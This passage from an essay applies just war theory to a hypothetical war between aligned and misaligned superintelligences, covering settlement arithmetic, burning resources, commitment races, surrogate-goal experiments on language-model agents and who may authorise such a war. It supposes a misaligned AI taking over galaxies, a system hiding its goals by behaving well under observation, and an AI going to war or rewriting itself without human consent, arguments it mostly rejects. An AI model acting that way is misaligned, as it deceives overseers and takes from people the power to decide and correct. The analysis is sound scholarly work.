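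Denial can also prevent an invasion. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) discusses civilisations that lie dormant until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, and that have to protect their stores while they wait. It argues that if both civilisations want only resources, scorched-earth tactics may make any invasion irrational, because the invader uses up its own resources and gains nothing. The defender doesn't need to burn everything. Suppose the misaligned side would have to use 3% of all resources to capture a region that holds 10%. If the aligned side can first burn more than 7% of all resources within that region, the invader would use more than it captured.

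If the misaligned side invades anyway, each unit that the aligned side then burns goes from being worth v to being worth nothing. If v is 0.1, burning 0.07 destroys 0.007 of value. The misaligned side can calculate this too, so it may doubt that the aligned side will carry out its threat. If v is 0, the aligned side loses nothing it cares about by burning resources, so the threat is much easier to believe.

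### War compared with a settlement

Written for any chance of winning p and any share destroyed d, the two values from the running example are

value of war = (1 − d)(p + (1 − p)v)

value of a settlement = s + (1 − s)v.

With p at 0.7 and d at 0.2, war is worth 0.56 + 0.24v. The least share the aligned side should accept is the s that makes the two values equal:

s = (0.56 − 0.76v) ÷ (1 − v),

which is the same as

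s = 0.76 − 0.2 ÷ (1 − v).

| v | Value of war | Least share the aligned side should accept | Distance below 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.584 | 0.538 | 0.222 |
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.2 |
| −0.5 | 0.44 | 0.627 | 0.133 |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.1 |
| −9 | −1.6 | 0.74 | 0.02 |

The worse the misaligned side's use of a galaxy, the larger the share of galaxies the aligned side should insist on. But the smallest share it should accept never reaches 0.76, the most the misaligned side would concede. If the aligned side gets 0.76, the misaligned side keeps 0.24, which is what it could expect on average from a war. However bad its goals are, the misaligned side can therefore be expected to do no more harm under this settlement than after a war, and the aligned side gets an extra 0.2 that a war would have destroyed.

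Going to war instead of making a deal wouldn't reliably prevent the suffering, because the aligned side loses three wars in ten. This weakens the objection, which many people would raise, that nobody should make a deal with something that fills galaxies with suffering.

An aligned side could respond by planning to burn whatever is left whenever it is about to lose. War is then worth 0.56 to the aligned side whatever v is, because the misaligned side never ends up with anything. If v is −1, the aligned side should now refuse any share below 0.78, which is more than 0.76. But the misaligned side can now expect nothing from a war, so it should accept much less than 0.24, and every division that gives the aligned side between 0.78 and 1 is better for both. The same reasoning applies to any war plan that wastes something. If the misaligned side gets what it could expect from the war and the aligned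 side gets everything else, neither is worse off.

But the range of possible deals narrows as v falls. When v is 0, the two sides can overestimate their chances by a combined 25 percentage points and still find a division that both prefer to war. When v is −9, the aligned side needs at least 0.74 of the resources. If the misaligned side thinks its chance of winning is 33 percent when it is really 30, it will hold out for 0.264, which leaves only 0.736. A settlement with a very bad rival is therefore still possible in principle, but small misjudgements are much more dangerous.

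The table also gives reason to doubt the 60–40 agreement. Once v is below −0.25, the aligned side should want more than 0.6, and at −1 the agreement is worth 0.2 while the war is worth 0.32. By this arithmetic, an aligned side that learned how badly its rival treated the minds in its galaxies would do better to fight than to keep the agreement. It would still have to ask for a better division first, since any share above 0.66 would be worth more than the war. It would also need a just cause, which can't be established by this arithmetic.

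### When the rival would take everything

Suppose no settlement is available and the misaligned side will take everything unless someone stops it. If the aligned side yields, the future is worth v.

If v is 0, even a war that destroys 99 percent of all resources is better than yielding by this measure, since it leaves an expected 0.007. If v is 0.05, the aligned side should fight only if

(1 − d)(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05) is more than 0.05,

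and this fails once the war destroys more than about 93 percent. The limit falls quickly as the rival's use of resources gets better. It is 86 percent when v is 0.1 and only 41 percent when v is 0.5.

If v is negative, destroying everything is better than yielding, because destruction is worth 0. If v is below about −2.3, the surviving resources would do more harm than good on average, even though the aligned side wins seven wars in ten. The formula then gives the even stranger result that a war scores higher the more it destroys.

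Proportionality therefore depends less on the amount destroyed than on the alternative to war and whether v is above or below zero. A war that destroys 99 percent of everything can be proportionate when the alternative is total loss, but not if the misaligned side credibly offers 1 percent of the galaxies, because 0.01 is more than 0.007. When v is 0, even a war that destroys only a fifth is disproportionate if the alternative is the 60–40 agreement.

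### How fragile the answer is

Suppose the aligned side has studied its rival and is 80 percent confident that v is 0.1. Perhaps the machines that do the rival's research mildly enjoy it. It gives the other 20 percent to the possibility that they suffer and v is −0.5. The average is

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.02.

On these figures, an aligned side that can't win should destroy all the resources before its rival gets them. Yet it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that this would be a terrible mistake, because the rival's future would be good. If that confidence rose to 84 percent, the average value of letting the rival have the resources would be slightly above zero, and the aligned side should leave them intact. What happens to twenty billion galaxies would therefore depend on a difference in confidence that nobody knows how to measure.

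There are serious arguments for putting v on either side of zero. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published in August 2025, asks how good the future could be if nobody aimed at what is good. They point out that almost any plan involves acquiring knowledge, building complex things and satisfying somebody's preferences. If some of these are good in themselves, people will produce some good without trying to. They have people in mind, but the argument would apply equally to DeepCent-2 and its endless research. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect such a future to come close to the best possible one, because someone who values books only for their contents will end up with far fewer than a collector. So this argument supports a v above zero, though perhaps not far above.

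Few people who study the subject rule out futures that are worse than nothing. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that the essay series leaves such futures out to keep its argument focused, and that he and MacAskill don't think they are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

Even an aligned superintelligence that knew everything happening in the rival's galaxies might not know whether v is positive or negative. Suppose that 99 percent of the minds there are happy and 1 percent are in agony. If a mind in agony counts as much against v as a happy mind counts towards it, v is 0.98. If it counts a hundred times as much, v is −0.01. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we should be highly uncertain about which theory of value is correct, and an aligned superintelligence may be uncertain too.

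It would be far better to find out before burning anything. If the aligned side could keep its ability to destroy the galaxies, learn whether the machines suffer, and act only if they do, the expected value would be

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08,

compared with 0 for burning everything now and −0.02 for yielding. The difficulty is that a victorious rival probably won't leave the weapons in its enemy's hands for long.

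### What the arithmetic leaves out

#### Bystanders

The formula gives a burned galaxy a value of zero whether or not anyone lived there. But living people, unlike those who might have been born in an empty galaxy, have a claim not to be killed. When v is −0.02, total destruction scores 0.02 higher than yielding, even though it kills everyone in the aligned side's care and every innocent mind on the other side. If the misaligned side would have let those people live, the aligned side would be killing them to prevent suffering that they have no part in, and a gain of 0.02 on a scale of possible futures is a poor justification for that.

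Proportionality should not depend on the total alone, even though 0.02 of everything reachable is an enormous amount, with room for 2 × 10³³ lives on Bostrom's smaller estimate. With numbers this large, counting only the total would justify killing everyone who exists if v were estimated to be even slightly below zero. An aligned side that reasoned this way would be at least as dangerous to the people in its care as many misaligned ones.

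#### Irreversibility

Nobody can rebuild a burned galaxy, but one that the misaligned side controls might still be put to some good use, because over billions of years that side could change its goals, sell the galaxy or collapse. So v should be an average over everything that might later happen to the galaxy, not just a measure of what the misaligned side wants now.

But surrender may also be irreversible. If Millidge is right about the defender's advantage, the aligned side could never retake a fortified galaxy, and stars that its rival has taken apart for paperclips are as lost as burned ones. The main difference is speed. Using up a galaxy can take billions of years, which leaves time for something to go unexpectedly well, but denial works only if the aligned side finishes before its rival arrives.

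#### Third parties

The formula has room for only two users of a galaxy. Suppose there is one chance in ten that a third civilisation will eventually get the galaxies, and that it would make each unit worth 0.5. The average of −0.02 then becomes

0.9 × (−0.02) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.032,

and the case for burning them disappears.

A third civilisation that already exists has a stronger complaint, as a bystander, though neither side would usually gain much by harming a weak one. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013) argues that a civilisation capable of travelling between the stars would gain almost nothing by wiping out a species that can't, because such a species is no threat and one more planet is trivial to a civilisation that can live in open space. This is a reason to worry less about raids for resources, but it doesn't apply when the aim is to deny resources to a rival. An aligned side that wanted to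 leave its rival nothing would have to destroy the planets of harmless species too.

### Threats to destroy everything

A threat of total destruction may look like a way to avoid these problems, since a threat that works burns nothing. Suppose v is 0, and the two sides could keep the 60–40 agreement. The aligned side instead threatens to destroy everything unless it gets 0.76. If the threat works 95 percent of the time and otherwise ends in total destruction, the aligned side can expect

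0.95 × 0.76 = 0.722,

which is more than 0.6. By this measure it should make the threat as long as the chance of failure is below 21 percent. The last-resort test rules this out, because an acceptable agreement was available. The sum also ignores what happens when threats become a habit. If each of a series of disputes carries a 5 percent risk, the chance that everything is gone after fourteen of them is slightly more than half.

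A threat also has to be credible. If v is above zero, carrying out the threat would leave the aligned side worse off than yielding, so the rival has little reason to believe it unless the aligned side binds itself in advance. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the ability to make such commitments would let AI systems trust each other's promises but also make extortion and brinkmanship easier. It describes the danger of a "commitment race", in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other. If the aligned side has irrevocably committed itself to accept no less than 0.76 and its rival to accept no less than 0.4, neither can back down.

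Kavka defended nuclear deterrence, but he identified a problem with nuclear threats that applies especially strongly here. Sincerely intending to retaliate might do the most good, because a sincere intention deters best. But a good person who knows that retaliation would be monstrous can't simply decide to intend it. She would have to make herself into somebody who would really do it. A superintelligence could do this by rewriting part of itself. It would gain a better bargaining position, but the galaxies would then be in the care of a system willing to burn them all.

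#### When the misaligned side makes the threat

An aligned side is more likely to receive such threats than to make them. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over resources. Whatever he does, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that those who hold the correct moral view will make fewer threats, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

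*Convergence and Compromise* treats threats to destroy good things as less worrying than threats to create bad ones, because a threatener can usually get more leverage from the latter for the same sacrifice. One of its footnotes gives an example in which carrying out threats uses 1 percent of all resources. If bad things count for no more than good ones, the future loses at most 2 percentage points of its value. If they count for a hundred times more, the future as a whole is worse than nothing. So a misaligned side that threatened to fill 1 percent of the universe with agony could be making a worse threat than one that threatened to burn half of it, even though the first threat would use far fewer resources.

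MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that requires some sacrifice. They haven't studied the problem in depth, and they note that very little work on it is public, partly because people fear that writing about threats will encourage them. They also doubt that a legal system could easily solve the problem. Existing laws against blackmail and duress wouldn't rule out every such threat, and the parties might not agree to a law that did.

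One proposed defence is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that the potential victim adopts to divert threats towards something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his AI bargaining agent to treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as equally bad. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, so she has no reason to object. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob is unharmed.

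They tested whether agents built on language models could do this, using 101 scenarios that each paired an ordinary threat with an equally expensive threat to burn money. The agent was supposed to respond to both in the same way. Just explaining the idea in the instructions worked poorly. Further training on examples worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model detects a threat to burn money, translates it into the ordinary threat, and then answers the translation without seeing the original. The three-step procedure also changed the model's behaviour least in situations without such a threat.

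The aligned side might similarly make itself object as much to its rival wasting some energy in a barren region as to its rival creating minds in agony, provided that both would take the rival the same resources. It would first have to convince the rival that the new goal was real. It could still lose galaxies to extortion, because the new goal protects only against the harm done when a rival carries out its threat. The goal also would not stop a rival that wanted the agony for its own sake. The experiment used small choices about money, and the models given further training were versions of GPT-3.5, so it is only weak evidence about superintelligences.

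### Precedents for limits on destruction

#### The nuclear debate

Nuclear weapons made governments ask for the first time whether their cause could justify the end of civilisation. Nuclear pacifists concluded that no cause could. They accept that past wars may have been just, but hold that modern weapons make it practically impossible for a war to be proportionate. Lango quotes Walzer's remark that nuclear weapons "explode the theory of just war".

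The conference of American Catholic bishops, now called the USCCB, held in its 1983 pastoral letter *The Challenge of Peace* that destroying civilisation in a total war would be a "monstrously disproportionate" response to aggression by any nation. The bishops also held that nobody may directly take innocent lives for any purpose, even in retaliation against enemy cities after one's own cities have been struck.

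The bishops' judgement about proportionality doesn't transfer directly. The feared alternative to nuclear war was Soviet domination, so v was well above zero, and at such values the formula also condemns a war that destroys nearly everything. Their rule against killing the innocent doesn't depend on v, so it would forbid the aligned side from destroying an inhabited galaxy to keep it from a rival, however bad the rival was.

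The letter also makes a practical argument, which may matter more. The bishops doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, because commanders would know little and have to decide quickly. They put the burden of proof on those who thought it possible, and concluded that nobody could be justified in starting a nuclear war, even on a small scale. A war between superintelligences could escalate too. Suppose the aligned side goes to war over the stolen tenth, expecting to lose a fifth of everything, but there is a 30 percent chance that the war escalates until nothing is left. With v at 0, that chance lowers the war's value from 0.56 to 0.39, which is less than the 0.5 the aligned side would have if it ignored the theft. An escalation risk of about 11 percent is enough to make the war worse than ignoring the theft.

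The bishops included comparative justice, a test that most modern lists omit. They wrote that no state should act as though it had "absolute justice" on its side, and that each side must use only limited means because its cause is limited. This is good advice for a superintelligence that has concluded its own values are worth 1 and its rival's 0.

They were less sure about threats. They asked whether a nation may threaten what it may never do, and they accepted nuclear deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament.

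#### Supreme emergency

Walzer allows one exception to the rule against attacking innocent people. In a supreme emergency, a community may override their rights to save itself. The danger must be imminent and much worse than ordinary defeat, such as the massacre or enslavement of a whole people. He thinks this may have excused Britain's bombing of German cities while the country stood alone against Hitler and had no other way to fight back, but not the later raids, which killed most of the victims, because by then Britain had allies and other means of winning. Walzer thinks a leader who uses the exception still has dirty hands, because he has done something terrible even if he had to.

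Losing unsettled galaxies doesn't meet this standard, however many are lost, because countries also lose territory in ordinary defeats, which Walzer excludes. The standard is met when a rival is about to kill everyone in the aligned side's care. The exception might then permit the aligned side to burn inhabited planets that the enemy needs for its attack, if nothing else would stop it.

Critics think the supreme emergency exception permits too much. Brian Orend argues that it can at most excuse what a government does under extreme duress, not make it right. And if the aligned side is about to burn a third civilisation's only planet to save its own people, that civilisation is also in a supreme emergency and may invoke the same exception to fight back. A principle that permits both sides to destroy each other is hard to accept as a justification for either.

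The International Court of Justice considered a version of this question in 1996, when the United Nations asked it whether nuclear weapons were lawful. It found that their use would generally violate the laws of war, but it couldn't decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake.

#### Environmental damage

The law on damage to nature is closer to the case of empty galaxies, because it can prohibit destruction even where nobody dies. The First Protocol bans methods of warfare that are meant or expected to cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the natural environment. The damage must meet all three conditions, and the negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades. Burning a galaxy would easily meet them. The ban has no exception for a good cause. The statute of the International Criminal Court is more lenient, since it makes such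 damage a war crime only if it is clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage. The Protocol's absolute limit can therefore conflict with the statute's proportionality test.

A 1976 treaty bans the hostile use of techniques that change the environment by manipulating natural processes. It covers outer space as well as the Earth, so a state that made another state's star explode might well violate the treaty.

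These rules developed for a planet that everyone shares and nobody can replace, so we can't infer from them how bad it is to lose one empty galaxy out of twenty billion. But they show that governments have been willing to ban some kinds of destruction in advance, without waiting to see how useful they might be in a particular war. That policy is clearly attractive for an agent that might otherwise destroy everything because v is −0.02.

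### The destroyed star in *Three Worlds Collide*

Eliezer Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is one of the few detailed stories about destroying a star to escape a rival's values. A human ship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their children, who are conscious and suffer terribly. The Superhappies are far more advanced and can't bear anyone suffering. They plan to change both other species. Humans would stop feeling pain and, in return for the Babyeaters' sacrifices, would adopt a harmless version of the Babyeaters' custom, eating young that had never been conscious.

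In one ending, humanity submits. In the other, part of the crew takes over the ship, returns to Huygens, a human system of fifteen billion people, and makes its star explode, which cuts the only route from the aliens to Earth. The process takes three hours and forty-one minutes, too short to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children. The planet's president demands nine hours, enough to get everybody out, and threatens to destroy the ship. Her adviser drugs her, and the star explodes on schedule.

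Destroying one star uses up a tiny share of all resources, but it is harder to defend than burning a billion empty galaxies, because it kills innocent people and because the alternative isn't obviously terrible. The Superhappies don't want to kill or enslave anyone. Some readers said they would rather have taken the deal, which in effect puts v close to 1. Others thought a humanity without pain or struggle would no longer be humanity, which puts v much lower. In the comments on an earlier chapter, *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader proposed taking revenge by destroying a star when it would hurt the Superhappies most, but revenge is not a relevant good, so it can't count in favour of any deaths.

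The tests are best applied to the president's request for more hours. Waiting would have saved nearly all of the fifteen billion people, at the risk that the Superhappies would arrive first. Suppose humanity had a hundred worlds of that size. If the change the Superhappies wanted were as bad as death, waiting would have been the better choice unless it raised the risk of their arrival by more than about 1 percentage point. If the change took away only a tenth of what makes a human life worth living, the threshold would have been about 10 points. The crew had fooled the Superhappies with a lie and had no evidence that the aliens were close behind.

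## Who may authorise the war, and who can stop it

The crew members who blew up the star at Huygens had nobody's permission. The planet's president, who had the best claim to speak for the fifteen billion people about to die, was asking for more time. Even if the crew got everything else right, many readers would feel the decision wasn't theirs to make. The test of authority requires that those who decide to go to war have the right to make that decision.

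### Whether a war needs an authority at all

Aquinas reserved war for sovereigns because a private person with a grievance can take it to a higher court, whereas a prince has no court above him. Two superintelligences have no court above them either, so his reason for excluding private persons doesn't obviously exclude them. But an authority is still desirable because war puts many people at risk, and somebody should answer to them for it. It also helps if somebody can order the fighting to stop and expect the order to work.

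In *Cosmopolitan War*, Fabre rejects the test of legitimate authority. She holds that the right to wage war comes from the basic rights of individuals, which a state merely protects on their behalf, so people may fight for those rights themselves when no state will. Suppose a dictator leads the resistance to an invader who means to kill the whole population. It would be strange if the population lost its right to a defence because nobody had elected him. The Notre Dame review of the book calls this rejection neither new nor particularly cosmopolitan. Lango also leaves authority out of his core principles, though he still thinks it matters morally.

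Fabre seems right about defence against slaughter. An AI that can stop the misaligned side from killing people doesn't have to hold a vote first. Her argument is weaker for a war over stolen empty galaxies or a distant danger, where nobody's basic rights are under attack yet and the decision trades gains for some against deaths for others. Anyone making that decision privately would have to gather evidence, hear objections and answer to the people affected, so the decision would hardly be private.

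### Who could hold the authority

The aligned AI knows most about the war, but neither that knowledge nor its good values give it standing to speak for anyone. A kind and brilliant neighbour may not sell your house without your permission, even at an excellent price. Lack of time is an excuse for not asking when weapons are already on their way, but seldom otherwise, because even waiting for answers from across the galaxy would lose almost nothing.

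Whether a war is proportionate can depend on whether the people the aligned AI serves agree to fight. McMahan (2015) argues in *Proportionality and Time* that people who volunteer to fight for a just cause may, up to a point, sacrifice their lives. A government that ordered the same people to fight could be acting disproportionately, even if the expected number of deaths were the same. So a war that would kill a million of the aligned side's people might be permissible if all of them had volunteered and wrong if the AI had decided for them. A majority vote achieves less, because the majority can't consent on behalf of the minority. Nor can anyone on the aligned side consent on behalf of a third civilisation or the innocent minds inside the misaligned side.

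The voters would also get nearly all their information about the war from the AI proposing it, and a superintelligence could probably talk them into almost anything. They would need a second system, with the same access to the evidence, to argue the other side.

A small committee of officials, like the one Safer-4 answers to in *AI 2027*, can meet at short notice and study evidence that billions of voters couldn't follow. But its members might also end up owning most of the galaxies, which could give them a personal stake in the decision. The committee could reasonably have the power to delay or refuse a war, but it shouldn't be able to start one without the consent of the people who would die in it.

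Outsiders can help test a side's claim that its dominance is worth fighting for. In *Ending War*, Rodin (2011) says he would find the claim that American dominance is good for the world, and therefore worth fighting to keep, much more plausible if outsiders sincerely made it. He thinks any state that believes it has a moral mandate to dominate the world is "touching delusional hubris". An aligned side that thinks the galaxies would be best under its control should find out whether anyone else agrees. Bostrom adds that two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop, and that outsiders can propose settlements that leave both better off. He warns that clumsy meddling can do harm or draw the outsider into the conflict.

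A third civilisation might have selfish reasons to encourage a war, since it could inherit whatever the two superintelligences left behind. Its objection would therefore be better evidence about whether the war is just than its support would be. There may well be no third civilisation within reach, in which case the aligned side can ask only its own people.

### Justifying a war beforehand and answering for it afterwards

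In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane propose a procedure for wars against dangers that are not imminent. A government that wants such a war must enter into a contract with a diverse group of states and put its evidence to the Security Council. It must also agree in advance to let an impartial body examine its claims and conduct after the war. The government faces sanctions if that body finds against it, and the states that opposed the war face sanctions if the body finds that the war was needed. A government that can't get the Council's approval may take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would have similar procedures.

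The proposal goes well beyond the United Nations Charter, under which a state that fights in self-defence reports on its own conduct and faces no set penalty if the report turns out badly. *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005) disputes the argument that preventive force may sometimes be right. Banta (2018), also a critic, still counts the proposal among the most sophisticated of its kind.

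The duty to present evidence beforehand is the part that survives best without a neutral body. The aligned side can show its evidence to its own people, to any outsiders and to its rival, and let all of them answer. The rival might even be able to prove that the supposed invasion bases are observatories. Waiting for answers has a drawback, as Buchanan and Keohane recognise. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop.

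Penalties are harder to arrange. Buchanan and Keohane foresee that a strong state might promise compensation and then not pay, so they suggest that it hand over assets in advance, as the United States and Iran arranged when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. Suppose the aligned side agrees to forfeit 0.2 of all resources if it wins the war over the stolen tenth and a review then rejects its case. Let c be its confidence that the review will uphold the case. Its expected share from fighting is

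0.7 × (0.8 − 0.2(1 − c)),

which is more than the 0.5 it would have if it ignored the theft only when c is above about 57 percent. If it had to forfeit everything it won, the threshold would still be only about 89 percent. A penalty can discourage reckless wars, but an aligned side that cared only about its share would still fight some wars on rather thin evidence.

Somebody also has to hold the deposit and be strong enough to withhold it from the winner, which may be the strongest thing in the reachable universe. A jointly built system like Consensus-1 might be strong enough. But two sides that could agree on such a system could probably use it to enforce a settlement, which would make the war unnecessary.

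The aligned side should drop the sanctions on those who oppose a war. Such sanctions discourage states from casting vetoes without careful thought, but without an independent judge they would let a superintelligence punish humans for refusing it permission to fight. The fallback coalition is also of little use if its members are the aligned side's friends, who share its values and probably its mistakes.

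### When both sides believe they are right

Vitoria also thought that a war could not actually be just on both sides, because if one side has the right to a city, the other has no right to keep it. But the side in the wrong may sincerely believe in its cause because of a mistake about the facts or the law that it couldn't have avoided. Its war is still unjust, but its good faith excuses it.

Vitoria did not think a ruler's belief in his cause was enough to make a war just. If it were, he wrote, the Turks would be fighting just wars against Christians, since they believed they were serving God. A ruler had to examine his cause carefully, consult wise people who could speak freely, and listen to the enemy's arguments. If doubt remained, whoever already held what was in dispute could keep it. A side that later discovered its error had to return whatever it had taken and still held.

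Some misaligned sides would not be in Vitoria's position. DeepCent-2, for example, knows that its goals are not humane. The harder case is a system whose makers tried to give it humane values and got them slightly wrong. It might sincerely work to fill the galaxies with, say, contented minds that never want anything. It would call itself the aligned side and feel as certain as its rival, and its arguments for war could be equally good.

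An AI's certainty about its own values is therefore not evidence that it is aligned. Suppose that at first each of the two AIs is equally likely to be the aligned one. If each would be certain whether or not it was aligned, the chances are still even after both say they are certain.

This matters a great deal for the decision to fight. Suppose exactly one of them is aligned, and the other's use of resources is worth nothing. The side that thinks it is aligned is right with probability a. If it is right, the war over the stolen tenth is worth 0.56. If it is wrong, the good future was its rival's, and the war is worth 0.24. Ignoring the theft is worth 0.5 either way, because each side then holds half. War is better only if

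0.56a + 0.24(1 − a) is more than 0.5,

which requires a to be above about 81 percent. The 60–40 agreement is better than the war however sure the side is, since it is worth 0.6 if the side is right and 0.4 if it is wrong.

Only evidence that a misaligned system would have trouble producing could take a that high. Good behaviour under observation isn't enough, because a patient deceiver behaves well too. Stronger evidence would be that the system had passed up large gains when it had every reason to think nobody would find out. Records of its training would help, as would tools that read its goals directly, provided the system itself didn't supply the tools. The evidence would also have to cover the system as it will be after the war, because a mind that rewrites itself to fight better may not keep its values. Evidence about today's systems falls far short of this, since developers rely heavily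 on behavioural tests and some models can detect when they are being tested.

Rivals can also check each other. If the misaligned side's inspectors searched the aligned side's code for any excuse to discredit it and found nothing, that would be better evidence than a favourable report from an ally.

#### A rule that both sides could apply

The simplest rule, that only an aligned superintelligence may start a war, would be useless because each side would think it qualified. Luban's objection to general licences for preventive war applies here too. Buchanan and Keohane observe that states at the World Trade Organization are reluctant to defend their own practices with legal arguments that others could later use against them. The aligned side should be similarly reluctant to argue that low v is a ground for war, since it should expect a rival with its own estimates of v to use the same argument.

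A rule that guides a decision has to work for someone who may be wrong in thinking their cause is just. McMahan remarks that most people who fight unjustly make this mistake. This is a reason for the rule to treat both sides alike, though somebody might object that the sides aren't equals and that the worse one gains an undeserved advantage. McMahan would agree that they aren't equals, because he thinks acts of war in an unjust cause can very seldom be proportionate, whatever the people fighting believe.

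The better rules therefore depend on things that both sides can check. One such rule is that a side may retake what a freely made agreement gave it, after offering to restore the agreement and opening its systems to inspection. The misaligned side could apply this rule too. If the aligned side stole a tenth of the resources and refused to return it, the rule would allow a war against it, as it should. Rules of this kind still let the aligned side defend its people and free tortured minds. They would also let the misaligned side free tortured minds, though it may have no interest in doing so.

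### Five million years without news

Millidge wrote partly with this kind of conflict in mind, imagining aligned AIs in our galaxy and rogue ones in others. An attacker firing a laser at Andromeda would first see the damage about five million years later, so whoever authorises a sustained attack authorises five million years of it before seeing any result. Our species is only about 300,000 years old, and the generation that voted for the war would be long gone by then unless its members lived extraordinarily long lives.

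A surrender message from the misaligned side would also take 2.5 million years to arrive. The aligned side would then stop firing at once, but beams already on their way would keep landing for another 2.5 million years, so the misaligned side would be under fire for five million years after it surrendered.

Nobody can recall a beam, but the aligned side can order a projectile to turn aside if the order reaches it before it hits. The time available to send that order is the same as the warning the defender would have, about 280,000 years for a projectile travelling at 0.9 of the speed of light. That time runs out before the aligned side can see any of the enemy's reaction to the launch.

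### Do past losses count?

Wars often do more harm than anyone expected, and even a just war may have to stop. *Ending Wars* (Moellendorf 2015) quotes Vitoria's view that a prince with every right to recover a city should give it up if the war would devastate several others. It is harder to decide what to do when the harm has already been done and a little more would achieve the aim.

Suppose the misaligned side is killing people in the aligned side's care. The aligned side correctly judges that stopping this is worth destroying up to 0.2 of all resources, nearly all of it empty, and expects to need that much. It destroys 0.2, but the killing continues. New and reliable estimates show that destroying another 0.1 would end it. Should the aligned side continue the war?

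Moellendorf says no, because the cause was worth only 0.2 and hasn't become more valuable because the war went badly. Others call this the Quota View. Fabre agrees. According to *Moral Sunk Costs in War and Self-Defence* (Uzan 2020), she worries that if earlier deaths count for less, proportionality will no longer do much to restrain killing.

McMahan was once attracted to the view that past losses count when deciding whether a war may continue, but he came to think that only future losses should count. He imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one person. We are to suppose that she may kill up to two people to save the five, but not three. When she pulls the switch, it malfunctions and kills two people standing nearby, but she repairs it in time to pull it again. Doing so would bring the total to three deaths, but McMahan thinks she may,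 because her choice now is the same as it was before the accident. It would be odd if a second bystander, who had killed nobody, were allowed to pull the switch and she were not. By the same reasoning, if another state could rightly take over an unfinished war, the original state could rightly continue it.

This argument is especially strong for machines. If past losses counted only against whoever caused them, a superintelligence could clear its record by handing the war to a new copy of itself. Moellendorf could reply that the losses count against the war, whoever is fighting it. The trolley case doesn't persuade him either. Someone who counts past deaths will see a choice between three deaths with the five saved and two deaths with the five lost. If three deaths were too many before the accident, they are still too many after it.

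Rodin takes a different view in *The War Trap* (2015). He describes a dilemma in which someone is permitted to contribute to a project that is wrong as a whole, because continuing is right when they consider only what lies ahead. If the cause is worth 0.2 and the aligned side has already lost 0.2, stopping now leaves a net loss of 0.2. If it continues and wins, it will have lost 0.3 in total and gained 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1. The war is a moral failure either way, but continuing is the smaller failure. Rodin compares this to a squatter who knocks over a candle. The squatter has no right to be in the house, but he ought to stay and put out the fire.

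Uzan puts most of these views into one formula. The destruction still allowed is the original limit minus past losses multiplied by the weight they carry:

| Weight of past losses | Destruction still allowed | Verdict on another 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the Quota View) | 0 | Stop |
| 80% | 0.04 | Stop |
| 20% | 0.16 | Continue |
| 0% (only future losses count) | 0.2 | Continue |
| −20% (past losses are a reason to go on) | 0.24 | Continue |

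The verdict changes if past losses count for half as much as future ones. Uzan reports that Lazar defends an intermediate view, in which past losses weaken some reasons for fighting, but not very fast.

Politicians appeal to something like the negative weight in the last row whenever they say that the fallen must not have died in vain. McMahan thinks victory can partly redeem the deaths of soldiers who gave their lives for it, and that this may justify somewhat more harm to the enemies who killed them. This consideration has little or no weight against the deaths of innocent people. It would not apply to burned galaxies, because they are not lives given for the victory.

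The main objection to ignoring past losses is that a war could go on forever through extensions that are each reasonable. In the example, eight extensions of 0.1 would leave nothing in the universe to fight over. McMahan replies that a government whose forecasts keep failing should stop believing them. Suppose the aligned side began 90 percent confident that its forecasting method was sound, meaning right four times in five, and gave the other 10 percent to the method being broken and always predicting success too soon. After one overrun, confidence in the method falls to about 64 percent, and the chance that another 0.1 will end the killing is about 51 percent. That chance is worth 0.2 × 0.51 ≈ 0.103, barely more than the 0.1 the extension would destroy. After a second overrun, the chance is about 21 percent, worth 0.04, and the war should stop.

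So the aligned side may perhaps continue once, if it has no less harmful way to stop the killing, but the case for continuing a second time is weak. Rodin similarly wants stronger evidence for a revised forecast than for the original one. Moellendorf would still object that nothing in principle limits the total harm, and a commander who can always find a reason to trust the next forecast would prove him right. Uzan answers that people can misuse the Quota View too, which is true, since they can set the quota too high at the start.

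### Conditions to set before launch

Unlike a government on Earth, which can reconsider a war every day, an aligned side fighting across intergalactic space has to do most of its reconsidering before it fires.

The aligned side should set a loss limit that allows for damage it can't see yet. Suppose a bombardment destroys 2% of the resources at stake every million years, and the limit is 20%. When reports show that 10% is gone, five million more years of fire have already landed or are on their way, and they will destroy the other 10%. The aligned side must stop then. If it destroys resources twice as fast, it must stop when the first report arrives, before it has seen any losses. A slower attack therefore lets it learn more from the reports before it has to stop.

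The limit should also account for the losses that defeat would bring. Rodin argues that the cause must justify the combined expected losses from fighting the war and from being defeated, because once a war has begun, avoiding defeat becomes a reason to keep fighting. He allows this reason only to a side whose war is just. So if the aligned side discovers that the rival never broke the agreement, it can't keep fighting to save the galaxies it staked.

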